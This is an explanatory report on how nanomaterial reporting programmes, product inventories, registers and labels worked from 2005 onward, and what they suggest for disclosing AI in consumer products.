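# Nanomaterial inventories, registers and labels as precedents for disclosing AI in consumer products

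## Nanomaterials, unknown hazards and four kinds of disclosure

A nanomaterial consists largely of particles about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A human hair is roughly 100,000 nanometres wide. By the early 2000s manufacturers were putting nanomaterials into sunscreens, clothing, tyres and sports equipment, but toxicologists had studied few of these materials and no government had a list of the products. From 2005 onwards governments and independent groups tried to identify the products through appeals to industry, online catalogues, compulsory registers and wording on ingredient lists. Efforts to have companies disclose artificial intelligence in consumer products face some of the same difficulties, and the nanomaterial schemes ran long enough to leave a record they can draw on.

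### What counts as nano

Under the definition that the European Commission adopted in 2011 and repeated in its *Impact Assessment* (2017), a material is a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. The particles may be natural, accidental or manufactured, and either loose or in clumps.

Because the definition counts particles by number, a powder can qualify with very little of its mass in small particles. Suppose a powder mixes spheres 20 nanometres across with spheres 250 nanometres across. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter, so one large sphere weighs as much as about 1,950 small ones. The powder could meet the definition with only 0.05 per cent of its mass in the small spheres. This helps to explain why, as the European Commission notes, many long-established pigments and cosmetic ingredients qualify although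 nobody designed them as nanomaterials.

Britain used a different definition. Its environment department, Defra (2006), asked firms about "free" engineered particles (those not fixed in a solid) with at least two dimensions up to 200 nanometres. A material could meet the British definition but not the EU's, or the reverse, so any count of "nano products" depends on the definition used.

### Why size can change toxicity

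Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in most white paint. Sunscreen makers use much finer particles of it, which are almost transparent on the skin and still block ultraviolet light. The chemical formula is the same, but the finer powder has more surface, which is where a solid particle reacts with the tissue around it. For a sphere of diameter *d* and density *ρ*, the surface area per unit of mass is 6/(*ρd*), so reducing the diameter from 250 nanometres to 20 gives the same weight of powder 12.5 times as much surface. Very small particles can also pass through membranes and into cells that keep larger ones out.

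*Nanotoxicology*, a review by Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2005), describes an experiment in which researchers put coarse and 20-nanometre titanium dioxide particles into the windpipes of rats and mice. A day later, they washed out the lungs and measured the neutrophils, white blood cells that indicate inflammation. At equal mass, the 20-nanometre particles caused much more inflammation, but when the results were plotted against surface area, both sizes fell on the same curve. A safety limit in milligrams based on the coarse powder would therefore have been too lax for the fine one.

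None of this makes sunscreen dangerous. The animals received the powder directly into their lungs, while bathers spread it on their skin, and the reviewers call titanium dioxide "rather benign". They place PTFE fumes at the other extreme. PTFE is the polymer in non-stick pans, and when heated to about 480°C it gives off particles around 18 nanometres across. A 15-minute exposure to a low concentration killed many rats within four hours. After the fumes had aged for three minutes, the particles had clumped to more than 100 nanometres and the fumes were no longer toxic, though Oberdörster and colleagues thought a change in surface chemistry had most likely contributed to the loss of toxicity.

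"Nano" describes a size, and materials of that size range from nearly harmless to lethal. In 2017 the European Commission saw significant risks for workers who inhale nanoparticles without protection, but no sign that nanomaterials are on average more or less toxic than other chemicals. Buyers therefore learn very little about a product's danger from being told that it contains nanomaterials.

### What regulators did not know

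Risk depends on hazard, which is the harm something can do, and exposure, which is how much of it reaches people. To judge the risk of nanoparticles in sunscreen, a regulator needs to know what the particles do on and under the skin, how much sunscreen people apply, and which brands contain them.

Around 2005, regulators had almost no information about the hazards of nanomaterials or people's exposure to them. Few toxicology studies had yet addressed nanomaterials, according to *Principles for characterizing the potential human health effects from exposure to nanomaterials*, published in October 2005. The American government was using an estimate of about 80 consumer products containing nanomaterials. The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, found 212 when it searched online in 2005 and early 2006, counting only products whose makers advertised their use of nanotechnology, according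 to its *New Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory*.

This kind of ignorance makes it hard to start regulating. Defra held that it lacked the evidence to justify compulsory reporting, and proposed voluntary reporting and a research programme to gather it. Civil society groups replied in the consultation that this was not precautionary enough. They wanted the release of free nanomaterials into the environment stopped until someone could assess the risk, and one respondent asked for labels so that shoppers could decide for themselves. Defra answered that it needed evidence before making new rules, including rules on labels. This position was weak because companies held much of that evidence, including which products contained which nanomaterials, and Defra had decided not to compel them to report it.

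### Four instruments

Governments and outside groups used four instruments to get at the information.

| Instrument | Who supplies the information | Who can see it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting programme | Firms that accept a government's invitation | Officials; the public sees summaries and whatever firms agree to release | Officials, who cannot demand what is missing |
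| Inventory | A third party, mostly from manufacturers' claims | Anyone | Usually nobody |
| Register | Firms, because the law requires it | The authority; it need not publish or name products | The authority, starting from the firms' own declarations |
| Label | The manufacturer, on the product or packaging | Anyone who picks up the product | Enforcement bodies, if they test samples |

All four are weakest in the last column. British officials expected firms to leave parts of the reporting form blank, and Defra promised to keep submissions confidential unless their owners agreed otherwise. An inventory depends on what companies choose to advertise. In 2011 Andrew Maynard, then director of the Risk Science Center at the University of Michigan, described a trend of manufacturers dropping voluntary mentions of nano ingredients from packaging and websites, according to *Engineered Nanoparticles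 in Consumer Products*. If that continued, an inventory could shrink while use of the materials grew.

Mandatory reporting gets more firms to respond, but it does not ensure that their reports are accurate. The EU requires cosmetics companies to notify it of products containing nanomaterials, and the European Commission delayed a public catalogue based on those notifications because so many were inaccurate. Labels are also hard to check, because doing so requires detecting particles inside a cream or food. As late as 2013, *Towards a Consensus View on Understanding Nanomaterials Hazards and Managing Exposure* listed reliable measurement in consumer goods among the main obstacles to studying exposure.

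A 2012 French decree requires manufacturers, importers and professional users to report substances in nanoparticle form to the state, which keeps the reports in a register called R-Nano. Accounts of this history often mistakenly say that France introduced a nano label that year, but the decree doesn't require any labelling. The word "[nano]" in ingredient lists comes from EU product law on cosmetics, food and biocides (products that kill pests or germs).

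The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, the think tank that counted the 212 products, ran the best-known American inventory through a Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies set up with the Pew Charitable Trusts. Congress founded the Center in 1968 as a memorial to President Wilson, which may be partly why the inventory is mistaken for a government list, but the Center has no regulatory powers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) only used the list, and the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) warns that the Center does not verify whether a product contains nanomaterials.

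### Timeline, 2005 to 2026

- **2005.** In June the EPA holds a public meeting on a possible voluntary programme. The Wilson Center's project begins compiling products.
- **2006.** The Wilson Center publishes its inventory in March. Britain opens its voluntary scheme in September.
- **2007.** By April the British scheme has six submissions, two of them from universities, as reported by Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK’s Voluntary Reporting Scheme*.
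- **2008.** In January the EPA opens its own voluntary programme, to run for two years.
- **2009.** The European Parliament asks the Commission for a definition of nanomaterials and a public inventory of them.
- **2011.** The Commission adopts its definition.
- **2012–2013.** France issues its decree in February 2012, and the reporting duty takes effect in January 2013. Norway adds nanomaterials to its existing register of hazardous chemical products in 2013. The Wilson Center relaunches its inventory that year with 1,628 products, according to the Wilson Center's *Inventory Finds Increase in Consumer Products Containing Nanoscale Materials*.
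- **2014.** Belgium and Denmark adopt compulsory schemes. First reports fall due in June 2015 in Denmark and by January 2016 in Belgium.
- **2017.** In April the Commission settles on an online "observatory" of existing information, in place of an EU-wide register. In August an American rule takes effect that makes reporting to the EPA compulsory for makers and processors of certain nanoscale chemicals.
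- **2025.** Three product databases with worldwide coverage are still going, the Wilson Center's inventory among them.
- **2026.** R-Nano is in its fourteenth year.

### The same first question about AI

A shopper cannot tell by looking at a toy or a thermostat whether it is an AI-containing product, meaning one that runs an AI model itself or sends data over a network to a model running elsewhere. The manufacturer may have bought the model from a developer and know little about how it was trained, much as a sunscreen brand buys its titanium dioxide from a chemicals company. The French register deals with this by tracking substances down the supply chain, requiring each reporting firm to also name its professional customers.

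Like "nano", "AI" also covers very different products, from cameras that sharpen photographs to chatbots that talk to children, so the presence of AI alone is weak evidence about whether a product is harmful. Titanium dioxide in a bottle stays titanium dioxide, but a manufacturer can update an AI product or replace its model a year after the sale, which can make a disclosure that was accurate in the shop wrong.

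Maynard, who had been science adviser to the Wilson Center's project, and Sean Dudley made the most direct published comparison of the two technologies in an October 2023 article for The Conversation, which accompanied their commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They recall that nanotechnology also raised an existential fear, the "gray goo" of self-replicating machines that would turn all matter on Earth into copies of themselves, as well as more immediate worries about health, the environment and jobs. People in the field had watched the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared the same would happen to nanotechnology. In the article's view, AI can learn from how they responded. They engaged early and repeatedly with people outside the field, such as activists, educators and policymakers, which led to partnerships, agreed standards and work through bodies like the OECD.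 Maynard and Dudley found AI in 2023 much more closed, with the White House consulting chief executives and the Senate hearing mainly from technical experts.

That is an insider's judgement, and the article does little to separate engagement from other reasons why nanotechnology escaped a lasting backlash. One rival explanation is that the highest-volume nanomaterials are old commodities, carbon black in tyres and silica in toothpaste, and that, as the European Commission observed, decades of use had produced no evidence of widespread, serious and acute harm to health. Maynard and Dudley also write about governance in general and do not mention registers, inventories or labels, even though Maynard had advised the project behind the inventory. Whether those instruments suit AI depends on how each one worked.

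### What each kind of evidence can show

Administrative records, the counts and files that a reporting scheme produces, are good evidence of who took part and what firms were willing to hand over. Officials need other sources to find out how many firms did not take part. The EPA tried to do this in 2008 by comparing its submissions with the Wilson Center's list and a commercial database of nanomaterials for sale.

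Catalogues cover far more products, but they record claims about nanomaterial content. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity* (January 2025) reports that the three worldwide databases list more than 10,860, 5,000 and 1,600 products. The sizes differ partly because the largest database also covers medicine and construction. Differences in method probably contribute too, since the European Commission complained that many such databases search for the word "nano" without confirming that the material is there.

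Laboratory tests can settle that for the products tested, and they are the only evidence here that does not depend on a company's word. But testing is slow and samples are small. Researchers also often pick products they already suspect, so the share that fails may be different in the whole market. Label experiments measure what people do with the information. Giving a label to one group and withholding it from another isolates the label's effect, but people may choose differently in a shop, where they spend their own money.

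Cost models estimate the burden of proposed schemes, usually by multiplying an assumed number of firms and reports by an assumed cost for each. They are most useful for ranking designs, because the same doubtful assumptions affect every estimate. Benefits are harder to estimate, since there is no market price for a regulator's knowledge of where a substance has gone.

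## Voluntary reporting to governments in Britain and the United States

Defra planned to run its Voluntary Reporting Scheme for two years from September 2006. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) thought the scheme could be useful but warned that it could not replace research, which the government still needed to fund immediately.

### Thirteen responses in Britain

Defra invited data from manufacturers, importers and users of nanomaterials, and from universities and firms that deal with nano waste. It set no minimum quantity for reporting. Respondents to the consultation had argued against a threshold, partly because they thought the government was unlikely to be overwhelmed with submissions, and it was not.

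One respondent warned that the length of the reporting form might put companies off and suggested separating core data from desirable data. Defra kept the long form but accepted partial answers. Firms could also send forms they had prepared for other governments, and Defra promised not to ask them for new animal tests. It wanted them to describe their test methods and to indicate when they held data they did not wish to disclose.

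The number of submissions rose to nine within about a year, then stalled. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reported seven from industry and two from academia in October 2007, and *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reported the same total in May 2008. The seventh quarterly report gave 11. The final figure was 13, according to the UK Government's (2009) reply to a report on nanotechnology by the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution.

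Officials first blamed the low response on unclear guidance. In July 2007 the government's Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances concluded that the guidance did not explain the scheme's purpose or its data requests clearly enough. Defra began rewriting it and planned a letter to industry and researchers on the scheme's strategic importance (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). In the summer of 2008 it also funded a telephone survey of companies and researchers, offering advice or a site visit to anyone willing to submit data. Only four more responses arrived after May 2008, which suggests that confusing guidance was not the main obstacle.

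John Roberts, a Defra official, offered a different explanation on 31 March 2009, in evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010). He said the scheme had "not been terribly successful" and pointed to the conflict between industry's wish to keep new developments confidential and the government's wish to know about them. Lord Crickhowell, a member of the committee, agreed and doubted that a company with a smoother ice cream or a lower-fat dressing would reveal how it had made it.

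Leatherhead Food International, a research and consultancy company for the food industry, suggested to the same inquiry that firms may have had little to report. There is some evidence for this, as the Food Standards Agency knew of only two kinds of nano food product on sale in Britain, colloidal silver supplements and a formulation of co-enzyme Q10. But Defra's scheme covered every industry, and the food industry was unusually cautious after the public rejection of genetically modified crops. Defra did not know how many British firms made or used nanomaterials, so it could not tell what share of them the thirteen responses represented.

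The Royal Commission recommended compulsory reporting. In June 2009 the government replied that it would design a revised scheme, closer to a simple checklist of who made or imported nanomaterials, in what quantities and for what uses. It had not decided whether this scheme would be voluntary, but if it was and industry again failed to respond, ministers would reconsider a mandatory one. Defra had declined to make reporting compulsory in 2006 for lack of evidence, and the poor response to the voluntary scheme had not persuaded it to do so.

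### The American programme

The American programme grew out of a gap in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main federal law on industrial chemicals. A company must notify the EPA before it makes a chemical that is missing from the TSCA Inventory, the official list of chemicals in commerce. The EPA identifies a chemical by its molecular structure, regardless of particle size. Silver is on the list, so a company that starts making silver in 20-nanometre particles does not have to report it as a new chemical.

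The EPA treats carbon nanotubes as new chemicals because it regards them as distinct from graphite and other listed forms of carbon. From January 2005 to the end of 2008 it received more than fifty new-chemical notices for nanoscale materials, including nanotubes. It could limit the uses of these materials, order employers to provide gloves and respirators, and require tests, but for nanoscale versions of listed chemicals it had to rely mostly on voluntary cooperation.

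The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008. Its Basic Program asked companies to submit information they already had on properties, hazards, exposure, uses and safety practices, ideally within six months. Its In-Depth Program asked them to sponsor new tests on representative materials under a plan agreed with the agency. EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by telephone and in meetings, and promoted the programme at more than 30 conferences and other events.

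By the July deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported 91 materials. By 8 December 2008, the total was 29 submitters and 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to submit. Even if all 29 submitters were on the list that EPA staff had contacted, fewer than one in five of those on the list had responded.

Most submissions described the material, its uses and the precautions taken in handling it. Very few included a study of its toxicity or what happens to it in the environment, and many of the materials existed only for research. Four companies joined the In-Depth Program, and all of them worked with carbon nanotubes or a carbon nanoparticle. The EPA could already order tests on these kinds of material through its new-chemical reviews, so these firms may have volunteered for tests they expected to have to do anyway.

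### How the EPA estimated what was missing

Unlike Defra, the EPA tried to work out how much had gone unreported, using a rough list of nanomaterials on the American market that its staff built from two outside sources.

The first source was Nanowerk, a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale, which contained 2,084 entries in July 2008. EPA staff removed materials outside the programme's scope, along with carbon nanotubes and other substances that would count as new chemicals. They grouped the remaining 1,332 entries by molecular identity, which gave 199 chemicals. Many of these looked like made-to-order research supplies, so the staff counted a chemical as commercially relevant only if the catalogue offered at least five forms of it, which left about 55.

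The second source was the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products, which then had 606 entries. EPA staff could identify or reasonably guess the nanomaterial in 467 of them. For this source, a chemical counted if it appeared in at least one product, which gave 48 chemicals.

They then combined these lists with the programme's own submissions up to 1 September 2008 and removed duplicates. This left 234 existing chemicals that somebody was making at the nanoscale, 91 of them probably for commercial purposes. Companies had reported 28 of the 91 to the programme. For 13 of those 28, the submissions covered only research, so only 15 chemicals had a report of commercial production.

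The share that companies reported depends heavily on what one counts:

| What is counted | Estimated total | Reported to the EPA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals made at the nanoscale, including for research | 234 | 34 | 15% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, with any submission | 91 | 28 | 31% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, with a submission on commercial production | 91 | 15 | 16% |
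| Individual nanomaterials likely to be on sale | More than 1,000 | Not stated exactly | About 10% |

The EPA said that "nearly two-thirds" of the commercial chemicals had gone unreported. By its figures the share was slightly more than two-thirds, or 84 per cent if research submissions do not count as reports. The figure in the last row is much lower because one chemical can be sold in dozens of sizes and coatings, and reporting one of them puts the chemical on the list.

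These totals are uncertain, as the EPA acknowledged, and they make the gap look larger than it was. Nanowerk did not separate research materials from commercial ones, did not regularly check whether listed materials were still available, and accepted suppliers' descriptions without verifying them. Both databases included foreign suppliers, and the EPA assumed their goods might reach the United States. Many of the listed products were cosmetics or pesticides, which may fall outside TSCA, so their makers had no particular reason to respond to this programme.

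Other flaws have the opposite effect, making the count of commercial chemicals too low. The Wilson Center's list covered only advertised nanomaterials, and Nanowerk left out some classes of material, such as nanoclays. The threshold of five forms excluded chemicals that the EPA knew from other work to be on sale. It is unclear how far the two sets of errors cancel out, and the EPA called the comparison preliminary. Still, the true total would have to be about 30, not 91, for even half of the commercial chemicals to have a commercial report, so most of the market probably did not take part.

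### One set of figures, two verdicts

The EPA decided that the programme "can be considered successful". In less than a year it had obtained data that it would not otherwise have had, especially on how companies protect their workers and what laboratories were producing. The submissions also led it to several companies that had not filed the required new-chemical notices for nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), and they covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the OECD had chosen for international safety testing.

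The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, used the same figures to call the programme a failure in its press release *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). It said that companies had reported fewer than one in ten commercial nanomaterials, had supplied toxicity or environmental data for a few per cent of them at most, and had kept much of the rest from the public as confidential business information. Richard Denison, a senior scientist at the Fund, accused the EPA of having "squandered precious time". Denison had sat on the federal committee that advised the EPA on nanomaterials, and said the committee had urged the agency more than three years earlier to start preparing compulsory measures alongside the voluntary programme.

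The EPA and the Fund barely disagreed about the facts, but the EPA compared what it knew in January 2009 with what it had known a year before, while the Fund compared it with what a regulator needs to judge safety. The Fund's comparison is fairer. In 2005 the advisory committee had proposed judging a voluntary programme first by its rate of participation and then by the amount and quality of the information, and the EPA itself concluded that it needed more of both. The EPA also admitted that it could not tell whether each participant had reported all of its materials. It said of the In-Depth Program that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials."

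### Why silence was safe

Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that companies should not need to be forced to disclose information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose every product has a safety score between 0 and 1, with the scores spread evenly, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. Each seller knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect the average score and pay 0.5, so any seller with a score above 0.5 does better by proving it. Buyers then know that the silent sellers all score below 0.5 and offer them only 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by proving their scores too, and the price for the remaining silent sellers falls to 0.125. This continues until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain, because whenever all sellers below some score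 *t* stay silent, buyers pay them *t*/2, and a seller at *t* does better by proving its score and getting *t*.

A cost of disclosure weakens the result without destroying it. If disclosure costs *c*, a seller discloses only when *t* − *c* is greater than *t*/2, which means its score must be above 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of sellers quiet, and a cost of 0.5 keeps all of them quiet. Losing a trade secret is a cost of this kind, so Roberts's explanation of the British result fits the model. But both governments offered confidentiality, which should have lowered that cost, and most firms still did not come forward. The model's assumptions about what sellers know, what they can prove and what buyers see were more of a problem.

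Sellers in the model know their own score, but few nanomaterial producers seem to have known theirs, judging by how little toxicity data reached the EPA. Suppose that nine sellers in ten have never tested their product. Buyers can't distinguish an untested product from one whose seller is hiding a bad result, so they value any product without a disclosed score at about 0.49, almost the average for all products. A seller that has tested its product and found a score of 0.2 therefore does best by saying nothing. Only about one seller in twenty discloses. A firm in this market has little reason to run the test, and the same holds for an AI developer that has never studied how its chatbot affects children.

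The sellers' claims must also be provable. In 2006, respondents told Defra that many suitable techniques for measuring nanomaterials did not yet exist and that many of those in use were not standardised, which made it hard to check one company's data or compare them with another's. The EPA could not establish the exact molecular identity of some of the materials that companies reported. A careless manufacturer could therefore claim the same safety record as a careful one and nobody could disprove it, so the claim would not earn the careful manufacturer a higher price.

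Finally, buyers have to notice which companies stay silent and think less of them for it. Here the companies reported to officials, and under Defra's confidentiality rule the public saw little beyond general quarterly summaries. The EPA did post participants' names and the non-confidential material on its website, but the list that the Environmental Defense Fund attached to its press release includes two submitters whose identities were confidential, and who therefore probably did not expect to win customers by taking part.

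To penalise a company for not reporting, a shopper would have had to know that the programme existed, which firm had supplied the nanomaterial in the product, and whether that firm had reported. Even then, not reporting was ambiguous, because a firm with no nanomaterials had nothing to submit. Any company that did not report could give Leatherhead's explanation of the low British numbers, whether or not it was true.

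### The 2017 reporting rule

In its 2009 report the EPA said it would consider using its powers under TSCA to fill the gaps. In *Out of Hibernation*, a commentary for the Center for Progressive Reform, Shudtz (2009) welcomed this but doubted that the law was adequate. Section 8(a) of the Act allowed the EPA to demand only health and environmental data that already existed, which is of little help if nobody has done the research. Section 4 allowed it to order new tests, but only after finding that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". The EPA needed hazard data to make that finding, so the companies best protected were those that had never tested anything.

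The EPA chose the section 8(a) route, which took more than eight years. The rule came into force in August 2017 and requires companies that manufacture, import or process certain existing chemicals as nanoscale materials to report once. According to InterNano, an information service on nanomanufacturing, they must supply the specific chemical identity, production volume, methods of manufacture, details of processing, use, exposure and release, and any available health and safety data. Companies that had made or processed such a substance in the three years before the rule took effect had a year to report. The EPA stressed that the rule implied no finding of harm and that it would use the information to decide whether to take further action.

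At least on paper, the rule closed the gap in information on production and use that the voluntary programme had left, since firms could no longer lawfully ignore the request. It did not solve the problem Shudtz had described, because firms must report only the data available to them, and a company that has never tested its material can comply without supplying any toxicity studies. The rule also requires only one report, so the EPA learns about each material at a single point in time and has no running record of sales.

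There seems to be no public count of reports under the rule to compare with the 29 submitters and 123 materials of 2008, and the comparison with outside databases does not seem to have been repeated. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether mandatory reporting brought in the missing two-thirds of commercial chemicals.

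## Product inventories built from manufacturers' claims

While officials in London and Washington waited for companies to submit data, staff at the Wilson Center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies compiled a Consumer Products Inventory from the companies' advertising. It began in 2005 as a PDF listing 54 products. Staff took all the information from the internet, so the inventory was cheap and needed no cooperation from industry.

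### How a product got onto the list

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies set three criteria for listing a product. Consumers had to be able to buy it easily, the manufacturer or another source had to identify it as nano-based, and the claim had to look reasonable to staff. Staff searched the web, followed up media reports and linked entries to the manufacturer's site so that readers could check them, though readers could confirm only that the seller had made the claim. The project did not test products, and it warned on its website that some entries were probably not nano.

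The warning soon proved justified. The inventory went online on 10 March 2006, and the Pew Charitable Trusts (2006) announced it that day as the first public list of its kind. By 14 March journalists had cast doubt on two of its 212 products by asking the companies about them. *Forbes* had named O'Lala's chocolate chewing gum among the top ten nanotechnology products of 2005, but the chief executive told the *New York Times* that the company had only prototypes and that "they aren't gum". The founder of Colorescience told NPR that the particles in its eye and lip serum now seemed too big to qualify. Staff removed both products in April, according to the change log of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. GreenPan cookware stayed on the list until August 2010, when staff found that it had been listed by mistake.

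According to *Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory is Overhauled*, a consultancy's blog post, the early inventory included the Hummer H3, the "nano Hummer", because it was smaller than other Hummers.

### A list read as a market survey

By March 2015 the inventory had 1,814 products from 622 companies in 32 countries, and people routinely quoted its total as a measure of the market. A 2010 search of Google Scholar found more than 700 academic publications that cited it, and by 2015 the project's website had over 2,500 citations. The EPA used it to estimate what companies had left out of the voluntary programme. When a team at Virginia Tech surveyed 68 nanotechnology experts, 88 per cent had used the inventory in their work and about half had taken research data from it. The team had invited people already active in the field, and fewer than half replied, so the survey shows little about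 how non-specialists used the list.

Todd Kuiken, a researcher at the Wilson Center, said the inventory was meant to stimulate discussion and that people were "misusing the information" to make claims about safety and toxicity, according to Physics Today's *Taking stock of the nanotechnology consumer products market* (2014). Stacey Frederick, who studied nanotechnology markets at Duke University, thought it unfair to blame the inventory for inaccurate estimates of the market's size, since its website carried disclaimers and people cited it because they had nothing better.

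The Wilson Center overstated what it knew about the products it counted. Its 2007 press release, *Nanotechnology Now Used in Nearly 500 Everyday Products*, credited the United States with 247 products "that contain nanotechnology", but staff knew only that someone had claimed they did. In a later announcement, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Reconsidering The One Thousand Nanotech Consumer Product Inventory*, the Center forecast close to 1,600 products within two years and warned that this would challenge American safety agencies.

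The list had about 1,300 products in 2011 and did not pass 1,600 until 2013. Its growth depended heavily on when staff had time to search for products. The project lost its funding in 2009. Staff added 212 products that August, none for the next eighteen months, and then 303 in March 2011. On a plot of the totals, the market would appear to stop growing and then jump by almost a third.

The totals were also barely adjusted for products that had disappeared. In 2013 the curators added 190 products and archived 288, yet the published total rose by 190, from 1,438 to 1,628. It is unclear whether the 2015 total of 1,814 also includes archived products. If it does, only about 1,200 had not been archived.

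### The overhaul

Virginia Tech paid $25,000 for a redesign, which went online in October 2013, and its team published the results in 2015. The team added fields for the nanomaterial's composition, size, coating, function and location in the product, and for the ways in which people might be exposed to it. It also rated the evidence for each claim in a field called "How much we know":

| Category | What supports the claim |
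|---|---|
| 1. Extensively verified | The manufacturer's data, plus several scientific sources or a test of the product itself |
| 2. Verified | The manufacturer's data, plus outside evidence about the nanomaterial |
| 3. Manufacturer-supported | A datasheet, microscope images or similar from the manufacturer |
| 4. Unsupported | The manufacturer's word alone |
| 5. Not advertised by the manufacturer | A claim from someone else, such as a news story or a shop |

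For 71 per cent of products, the team found too little information to support the claim that they used nanomaterials. Only nine products reached category 1. Sellers did not state which nanomaterial was in 49 per cent of the products, so a toxicologist could not assess them.

A claim without a datasheet may still be true, so the 71 per cent is not an estimate of how many entries were wrong. One entry in category 4 was an ice axe made of a patented steel called "Nanoflex", which the maker described as 60 per cent stronger than normal steel. The steel may well have nanoscale structure, but readers could not confirm that from the advertisement.

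The team hoped that outsiders would fill the gaps. Anyone with a legitimate purpose could register and propose changes, which a curator approved. By 2015 people had requested 557 accounts, but only about ten users from outside the project had suggested an edit. Most manufacturers had declined to provide information to the EPA, and they had little reason to provide it to the inventory.

### False claims and silent products

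A list built from claims has two kinds of error. Some sellers advertise nanomaterials that their products lack, and others use nanomaterials without mentioning them. If *N* products on the market contain nanomaterials, sellers advertise a share *c* of them, and sellers falsely advertise *F* other products as containing them, then the list has *L* = *cN* + *F* entries. A regulator wants to know *N*, which equals (*L* − *F*)/*c*.

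Curators know how many products their inventory lists, but not how many entries are false or what share of real nano products sellers advertise as such. If half the entries in a list of 1,800 are false and sellers advertise nine in ten real nano products, the market contains 1,000 of them. If one entry in ten is false and sellers advertise only one real nano product in ten, it contains 16,200. Trends are no more reliable. If the advertised share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, the number of genuine entries falls by a fifth even though no manufacturer has changed a recipe.

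Computer chips show how low *c* can be. By 2015 the transistors in ordinary phones and laptops had nanoscale parts, but few makers advertised them as nanotechnology, and the Virginia Tech team thought such products "grossly underrepresented". Yet years earlier the IEEE Spectrum columnist Dexter Johnson had complained that the project was listing individual PCs and Macs as separate nano products. Both complaints were fair, because the list included a few computers but most were missing. The Danish EPA's *Survey of Chemical Substances in Consumer Products* (2007) left out electronics with memory chips deep inside but included tennis rackets and golf balls with treated surfaces. That makes sense for a study of exposure, but it produces a very different count.

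The inventory overrepresented silver, an ingredient that sellers wanted to advertise. Silver appeared in 24 per cent of entries, more than any other nanomaterial, although world production of silver nanoparticles was only about 2 per cent of that of nanoscale titanium dioxide by weight. In October 2013 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies listed 383 products with silver and 179 with titanium, a category that includes titanium dioxide. Using those counts as a guide to production would overstate silver relative to titanium by a factor of about a hundred.

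The mismatch arises partly because a sock needs very little silver, so many products can share a small tonnage, and partly because the curators made a particular effort to find silver products. But manufacturers also have more reason to advertise silver. It kills bacteria, and "antibacterial" helps sell socks, food boxes and curling irons, whereas few buyers of white paint care how fine the pigment is.

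Hansen, Heggelund and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoproducts*, found the same pattern in a Danish list, the Nanodatabase. Food companies commonly use silica to clarify wine, beer and fruit juice, but no manufacturer of the more than 90 food and drink products on the list claimed to use it, and the two silica entries came from third parties. Carbon black is widespread in the car industry but was missing from the automotive category. The highest-volume nanomaterials were therefore among the hardest to find in the lists.

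### Why products left

Curators archived a product when they could no longer confirm that it was on sale or that the seller still claimed nanotechnology. Over seven years they archived the equivalent of 34 per cent of the 2015 total. A later version of the archive kept by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies contains 761 products. It gives the same mark to products that were out of stock, products from companies that had closed, and products still on sale without the word "nano", so it cannot be used to count the sellers who had dropped the claim.

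The Danish figures do separate the reasons for departures. Between 2012 and 2015, Hansen and colleagues recorded 59 products withdrawn from the market and 16 that had lost their nano claim, out of more than 2,200. The lost claims give some support to Andrew Maynard's 2011 remark that manufacturers were dropping the word, but on this evidence withdrawal from the market was a much more common reason. The count misses new products whose makers never mentioned nano, since those products had no claim to lose.

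A seller can stop advertising a nanomaterial without having to remove it from the product. In March 2008 the EPA fined IOGEAR, a Californian company, $208,000 for unsubstantiated claims that the nanosilver coating on its computer mice and keyboards killed germs. American law treats a product sold to kill microbes as a pesticide, which its maker must register. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The allure of nanosilver*, the EPA in practice pursued only products that made such claims openly. IOGEAR stopped advertising both the germ-killing and the nanosilver, which left buyers with no sign that the coating might be there. The company was not required to remove the silver, and it declined to say whether it had.

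Fashion probably mattered as well. The consultancy wrote in its 2013 blog post that calling a product "nano" had become less popular because of doubts about what the word meant and whether there were health risks. This is one consultant's impression, but it is consistent with Maynard's.

### The critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism of the inventory is *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies*, by Berube, Searson and colleagues (2010). In January 2010 they searched the inventory for carbon, gold, silver and iron and checked the linked website for each of the 391 products they found. They confirmed that 193, or 49 per cent, were on sale. Another 80 were unavailable, and they could not tell for the other 118, often because the links were dead. About 39 per cent came from firms that sold only to other businesses, although the inventory was supposed to cover products consumers could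 readily buy. The tennis racket maker Babolat told them by email that its rackets contained no carbon nanoparticles, contrary to its entry.

Berube and colleagues concluded that the inventory was neither reliable nor valid enough to serve as evidence of how widespread nanotechnology was. Their case is strong on whether the products were available. It is weaker on whether the products used nanotechnology, because the researchers tested nothing and judged each product by the claims on its website. Their finding that every silver product used silver nanotechnology, for instance, shows only that the sellers said so. They also counted it against the inventory that 20 of its iron products seemed to involve no iron nanotechnology, but their results for "iron" included flat irons and curling irons, as one would expect from a search of product names. They complained that "almost anyone" could post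 a product, but staff reviewed suggestions before listing them.

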